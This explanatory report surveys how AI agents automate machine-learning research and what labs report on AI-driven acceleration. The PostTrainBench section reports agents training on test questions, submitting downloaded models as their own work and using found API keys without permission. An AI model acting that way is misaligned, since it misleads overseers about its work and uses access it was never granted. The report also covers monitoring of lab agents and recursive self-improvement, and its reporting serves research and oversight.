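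Four of the methods use no language model: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses decision trees as its surrogate. Two are versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate. One agent picks values for the 14 hyperparameters, and another edits the script freely, as in autoresearch. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main tests used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and some used Claude Opus 4.6. All searches started from a loss of about 0.991.

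| Method | Best loss (average of three searches) | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
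| LLAMBO, as in the original paper | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, public version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent choosing 14 values, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Language models did badly when they could only choose numbers. Both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, although they had a record of earlier trials to learn from. The agent that chose 14 values made such small changes that it hardly improved on the starting script.

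The agent tied with TPE when it used Claude Opus 4.6 and could edit freely. Ferreira and colleagues write that it still fell short, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the standard deviation between searches, too small for three searches per method to show which is better. The comparison also favours the agent in one respect, because the 24 hours did not include the language model's thinking time, while TPE needs almost none.

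In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes the settings for every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal along with CMA-ES's internal state and recent results, and it may substitute its own settings. CMA-ES once proposed a batch of 61 sequences, and the language model changed it to 64, since GPUs handle powers of two efficiently. It also limited every layer to nearby text, which saves memory. That trial got the best score in the search so far.

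It is less clear how much the language model's knowledge contributes to Centaur's results. In the search that produced this example, the language model controlled 32% of trials but produced only 25% of the improvements. With a tiny model of 0.8 billion parameters used in 10% of trials, Centaur reached a loss of 0.9744 over two searches, nearly as good as with Claude Opus 4.6. When Ferreira and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B control of 80% of trials, the loss rose to 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone.

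All of these results come from one task and one small model. Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and the agent did so much better with Claude than with Qwen that a newer model might well beat TPE.

### Post-training a model in ten hours

After its main training run, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into a useful assistant by post-training, which usually combines training on example answers with reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. An agent receives one of four small pretrained models, one of seven benchmarks to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It gets no starting code or training data. It may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model, and a language model checks for violations.

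In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's score on a test of writing Python functions. The pretrained model solved none of the problems. The agent downloaded about 200,000 programming examples and filtered out any that resembled the test. Training on them hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and measured a score of 28.7%. With the time left, it trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

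The table compares the best agent in the original test with two later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The official models are the versions the developers post-trained themselves.

| Benchmark | Pretrained | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
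| Python functions | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training gained least, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling.

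The early scores were less impressive than they look, because the pretrained models averaged 18.1% with no training when the prompt included a few worked examples. That is only five points below Claude Opus 4.6's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%, double the average from examples alone.

The official models are an imperfect human baseline. Their developers used far more computing but were building general assistants, whereas each agent trained a model for a single test. That narrower goal helps explain why the agents' models beat the official ones at function calling, where a model must produce a call in an exact format. A small model can learn a format in ten hours of training, but probably not how to solve competition mathematics.

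TrainExplorer ran on GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% in Claude Code's ordinary harness. In TrainExplorer's harness, the agent first plans possible approaches using a library of more than 300 papers. It then changes only one part of the training process per experiment, so it can tell what caused a change in the score. On the smallest model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning step and 34.2% when experiments could change several parts at once. These are the developers' own results.

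Rank and colleagues also caught agents cheating. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished assistant and submitted it as their own work. Others found keys to paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data.

### Training the agent itself

Developers can improve an agent at this work by giving it a better harness or by training its model. *Frontis-MA1* built 5,758 practice tasks in machine-learning engineering, each with data and an automatic scorer. It then trained an open model with 35 billion parameters to write and revise programs for such tasks, first on successful examples and then by reinforcement learning.

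The main test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past machine-learning competitions, with 12 hours for each on a consumer GPU. People entered the original competitions, so the results have a human baseline. With the same search harness, training raised the share of medal-winning results from 39.4% to 60.6%. An improved search raised it to 71.2%, more than GPT-5.5 achieved with Codex. Training also raised the share of NatureBench Lite tasks on which the model matched the best known result, from 50% to 70%.

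This training changes the proposer's own weights, but people designed and ran it, so Frontis-MA1 is a better improver that did not improve itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) applies the same idea to post-training by generating practice tasks from which a model can learn to post-train other models.

### Do agents change how a model learns?

An agent can succeed on PostTrainBench by finding better data, and in autoresearch by adjusting settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve the training algorithm itself. It includes ten research projects, each with its own algorithm, such as one for reinforcement learning or for removing unneeded weights from a network. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve a project's code. The benchmark then runs the revised code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores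 the resulting model on a test the agent could not use.

Each score is on a scale where 0.1 means the new code did as well as the original, and 1 is the best value the measure allows. For a result $x$ that beats the original result $x_b$,

$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{x - x_b}{x^* - x_b}$$

where $x^*$ is the best possible value. In one task, the original algorithm produced a model that passed 42.4% of tests of following instructions. Claude Opus 5 raised this to 62.2%, for a score of 0.41.

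The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. 124 attempts scored below 0.1, which means the agent made the algorithm worse or returned nothing usable. The scores look worse than they are because the top of the scale is often unattainable. In the coding task, a score of 1 would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard programming benchmark. Chi and colleagues had no human experts attempt the tasks, so it is unclear what a good researcher would score.

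Of the 263 submissions that the researchers could classify, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through its loss function, update rule, data or source of feedback. These had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes themselves may not have caused the higher scores. Letting the models reason for longer raised the share of submissions with such changes from 8% to 64%.

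Some of the largest gains came from redefining the task. In a game-playing project, agents stopped using reinforcement learning and instead trained the model to imitate perfect moves that a program had calculated. The trained model solved every test. In the pruning project, which removes weights in one step with no training, an agent added a round of training afterwards, which cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.4 to about 13. Both changes were allowed and useful, but the pruning result compares a method that includes training with one that doesn't, so it isn't evidence of a better way to choose which weights to remove.

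### Agents and alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares agents with human researchers more directly. It studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

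For each benchmark $b$, the score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the training closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so agents had to improve on all of them. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

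The best method for each of the ten problems also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours, and the team then implemented and tested the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in language-model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

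But the researchers never saw a result, while the agents could revise their methods after every test. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, and a single test might have shown the researchers what to fix. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that an agent with 150 attempts can beat an expert with one, which is useful to know when many attempts are easy to run, but it is weak evidence of whose ideas are better.

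A second test is more informative on that point. The agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research, so even those that chose their own direction were relying on human ideas that were already published.

In another of the team's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 did useful training work on a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, by writing training data for it. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automatic audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the search had used this same audit to choose the best attempt, and the early version had already had some training in good behaviour.

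### Research questions without a score

Much research has no benchmark score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data fall outside what a pretrained table model such as TabPFN can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model use and a further budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

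They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Without help, the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and run hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents gave up on good ideas after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing that the approach could not work.

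Neither agent spent even half of its language-model budget. They also exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified both papers.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the faults were serious enough that a blind reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too. The team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same problems, although that agent found realistic data. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

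### Small steps need a score

Agents do well when each attempt produces a reliable number within minutes or hours. They can then try many bad ideas without losing much, and small improvements add up. Attempts at the two open questions produced no such number.

That is only part of the explanation, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did get feedback. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the faults the researchers later found, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a different approach.

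Agents prefer small changes on tasks with a score too. More than half of the classified submissions to AI4AI-Bench changed only how training ran and left the original algorithm in place. *TrainExplorer* reports that Claude Code switched to a different training strategy only 9.5% of the time on PostTrainBench. Of the methods that Chen's agents proposed against sycophancy, 98% were variations on one published technique. This habit is fairly harmless when there is a score, since many small improvements can add up to a large one. It matters more on an open question, where the agent has to notice when it is working on the wrong thing.

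Agents' tendency to stick with one approach may not last. More reasoning made agents on AI4AI-Bench much more likely to change the algorithm, and TrainExplorer's planning step made its agents switch strategies 37.5% of the time.

### What the researcher still does

Agents can now run a full cycle of training experiments, including the debugging and data preparation that earlier search methods left to engineers. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) argues that AI can also search more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers could by hand.

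People still choose the question and build the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people supply the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They note that a new or rare kind of bad behaviour has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Other problems may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. People also have to check that agents follow the rules, since an agent allowed to edit the training code can cheat in many ways to raise its score.

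How much this holds agents back depends on what share of the work on leading models requires open-ended research and what share consists of improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know these shares.

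## How much of AI development do the laboratories say is automated?

Only the companies that build leading models can see how their researchers spend the day, and in 2026 several of them published figures on how much of that work is automated. Some figures count lines of code, others count the tasks that AI systems complete, and a few estimate how quickly the models are improving. These measures are easy to confuse, but a company can write far more code and finish far more tasks without its models improving any faster, if something else limits its progress. The companies collect the figures themselves, and in several cases they use their own models to do the counting.

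### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders have said that AI writes 90% or more of the company's code, a claim that Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had earlier disputed. The 90% figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining lines are in auto-generated files, which no person typed either.

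The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude writes 80% of that code, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. Most of Claude's code therefore seems to be additional, rather than a replacement for what engineers used to write. Engineers probably do type less than before, since the remaining 20% includes auto-generated files and lines that the system failed to attribute. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude it might never have been done.

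Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), gave a personal view of what such a rise implies for research. Suppose each result takes four hours of coding and four hours of other work. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, a researcher could produce two results a day instead of one, and would write twice as much code. An eightfold rise would then mean that each result used four times as much code as before, unless the other work had also become faster.

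Google measures its share of AI-written code differently from Anthropic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025, he said that well over 30% of its code involved accepted AI suggestions. An engineer who accepts a suggestion is still writing the program, whereas much of the code in Anthropic's figure comes from agents that work on their own for long stretches.

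### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures work instead of code. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels that currently matter most. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

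Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level AL3 or above, with roughly two thirds at AL3 itself. None was at AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

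Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July the company sampled 20% of the work each week and used a Claude-based agent to catalogue 15,000 tasks. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. Written records probably also underrepresent parts of research that leave little trace, such as rejecting an idea without writing to anyone about it.

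A fixed list of tasks would miss any new kinds of work that people move on to as Claude takes over the old, but Anthropic compared the July tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people. The boundary between the levels is a harder problem. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of them into AL4 at once. The jump to 26% is therefore good evidence that Claude needs less direction, but it doesn't show that Claude contributes 26 times as much.

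Supervision is also looser than a person watching each step. About 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed for August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw around 50 of them. The engineers who set the tasks presumably look at the results too, but they can't follow most of the work in between.

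### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

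By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total, as does one that spends eight hours on something a person could do in one hour.

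OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative. The company used an agent to classify whether researchers' requests to coding agents had succeeded, and grouped the requests by how long a person would need for them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, who works under direction, but it means an agent's success on a task of several days may include a good deal of human steering.

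Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. OpenAI would count some corrected tasks as successes, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output, but that share is hard to interpret because a decision about what to study may take one sentence, while the code to test it may take thousands of lines.

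Perhaps the most convincing evidence in OpenAI's report is that researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This evidence doesn't depend on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, but it concerns only troubleshooting, which is one of several things that slow research down.

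MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said in March 2026 that its model M2.7 had run more than 100 rounds of changes on its own harness. The number of rounds is a poor measure of how much the harness improved, because changes can be rejected. AIDE², for example, rejected most of the rewrites it tested.

### Fixed goals and research judgement

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

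These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Code that engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for instance, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The test is better suited to comparing models, and their scores improved greatly within a year.

Anthropic's agents have also done well on a research problem with a clear score: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the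 agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Choosing the next step in an investigation is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it to propose the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose step was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step above the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

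Since Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, a model could beat the researcher's choice in many of them with ordinary judgement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude may well be useful as a second opinion, but these results don't justify letting it overrule the researcher in general.

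### Has research progress kept up?

If research had accelerated as much as coding, Anthropic's models would now be improving many times faster than before. The company's own multiples are far apart:

| Measure at Anthropic | Comparison | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 | 8 |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output (median of 130) | March 2026, with and without AI | 4 |
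| Staff's estimate of their own productivity (average, informal polls) | October 2026, with and without AI | About 12 |
| Growth in the models' benchmark scores | Since October 2025 with the period before | 1.9 |

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate in the card is a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

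Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was also sceptical that month, and read OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. OpenAI says success rates rose from January to July, but those rates are for requests that researchers chose to give to agents, and they can rise partly because people learn what to delegate.

Newer evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, though much less than its output of code. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate, the 1.9 in the table, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The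 estimate is based on scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it roughly estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If models now improve at twice the old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace, but it doesn't confirm it, because METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

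The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Mythos.

Benchmark scores may exaggerate progress, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent rate look better. The staff estimate of 12 times, however, is much too weak to suggest that the true figure is far above two. Infobae reports that METR gave it very little weight because staff answered informal Slack polls with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Interviewees told METR that most of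 the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, with fully autonomous work contributing less.

### How much outsiders can check

METR's assessment is the most thorough outside check so far, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and gave commercial sensitivity as another reason for them. METR also depended on data that Anthropic had collected and chosen to share.

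METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's reporting twice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to the February 2026 risk report's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample and framing, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found the public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

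Anthropic has promised an analysis of the speed-up, and plans to give evaluators from several organisations continuing access to its internal data. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so the figures from OpenAI, Google and MiniMax still come only from the companies themselves. OpenAI says it and other companies should be legally required to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

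## Does automated design speed up AI progress as a whole?

Anthropic's code output has grown much more than its models' rate of improvement, which METR estimates has about doubled. A gap like this is normal when AI speeds up some steps of the work but not others.

### How much partial automation can achieve

Suppose that a share $f$ of the time needed for a piece of research goes on steps that AI makes $s$ times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

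$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

The first row uses the share of research and development that Anthropic says Claude led in August 2026. Even if Claude did that work instantly, research and development as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require a share of at least one half. METR's estimate is higher, probably because Claude also helps with work it does not lead. Anthropic rated over 90% of its work as at least a close collaboration with AI, and doing 90% of the work twice as fast would make the whole 1.8 times as fast.

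The formula needs a share of time, measured before AI took over the steps. Anthropic's index rates tasks instead, so 26% is too high if Claude tends to get the shorter ones. The formula also assumes that the steps happen in turn and that each result needs the same amount of each step. But a researcher can plan the next study while agents run the current one. People also do more of whatever becomes easy, and extra experiments may lead to better results. Both effects can make the true gain larger than the formula predicts.

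Faster research is also only one source of better models. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year better hardware multiplies the computing available for AI by 1.5, higher spending multiplies it by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms multiply what can be done with it by 3. Together, these increase "effective compute" about 11-fold a year. If automated design doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year, a tenfold gain in effective compute would take about 8 months instead of 11.

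### When better AI does better research

So far $s$ has been a fixed number. If each generation of AI is a better researcher than the last, the speed-up itself grows. Economists model this with an equation for the growth rate of software quality $A$, which can be measured as how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

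Here $S$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

If the number of researchers is fixed and $\beta$ is positive, growth slows. This is the usual pattern. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields from agriculture to semiconductors had needed more and more research effort to improve at a steady rate.

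Suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so $S$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate then varies as $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Take $\lambda = 0.6$ and a fourfold gain in $A$. If $\beta = 0.5$, growth becomes $4^{0.1} \approx 1.15$ times as fast. If $\beta = 0.8$, it becomes $4^{-0.2} \approx 0.76$ times as fast. Growth slows in the second case, even though AI does all the research, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the extra researchers can make up for.

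Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to argue that full automation could compress years of progress into months. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ in three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the critical value of 1, but two of the three 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) extend below 1, where progress would fade.

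Averaged over the subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months would become ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

The value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate of the researchers' effect includes some of the effect of computing power.

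This matters because the acceleration depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, not only on their ratio. If $\lambda$ were 0.6 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years. That would still be extraordinary, but people would have twice as long to notice and respond.

The true ratio could also be higher than the estimates. Most of them leave out improvements in post-training and harnesses, and a more capable system may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones. Even if the ratio is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve without limit.

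### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Chan's calculation starts from full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires

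$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates have been roughly threefold a year, so the term is about 1. The last term measures how strongly efficiency affects a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index; doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term, $e$, is how much research effort rises with each extra point, and it must exceed about 15%.

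Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, that is a gain of about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

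Even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and their labour is only part of what research requires. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may contribute more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold depends on uncertain estimates. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, while a newer estimate for the whole development process is tenfold a year. Using the newer figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this means research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold goes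 back up. The calculation can't settle the question unless companies publish more data, especially on how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running agents.

### What more spending on agents buys

The loop also depends on agents continuing to find improvements as they do more work. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage. Most of that time went on ideas that failed.

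METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people kept producing gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging fruit.

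If this is typical, running more copies of today's agents will not accelerate progress for long. However, the test was hard because people had already spent months looking for improvements to the code. It is also weak evidence about the next generation of models, which may be able to find harder improvements. The feedback model depends on that kind of gain in ability.

### Would computing power hold research back?

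Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to a day. At those rates, full automation would provide the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

All those researchers would need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing for experiments. This is the main argument that computing power would be the bottleneck.

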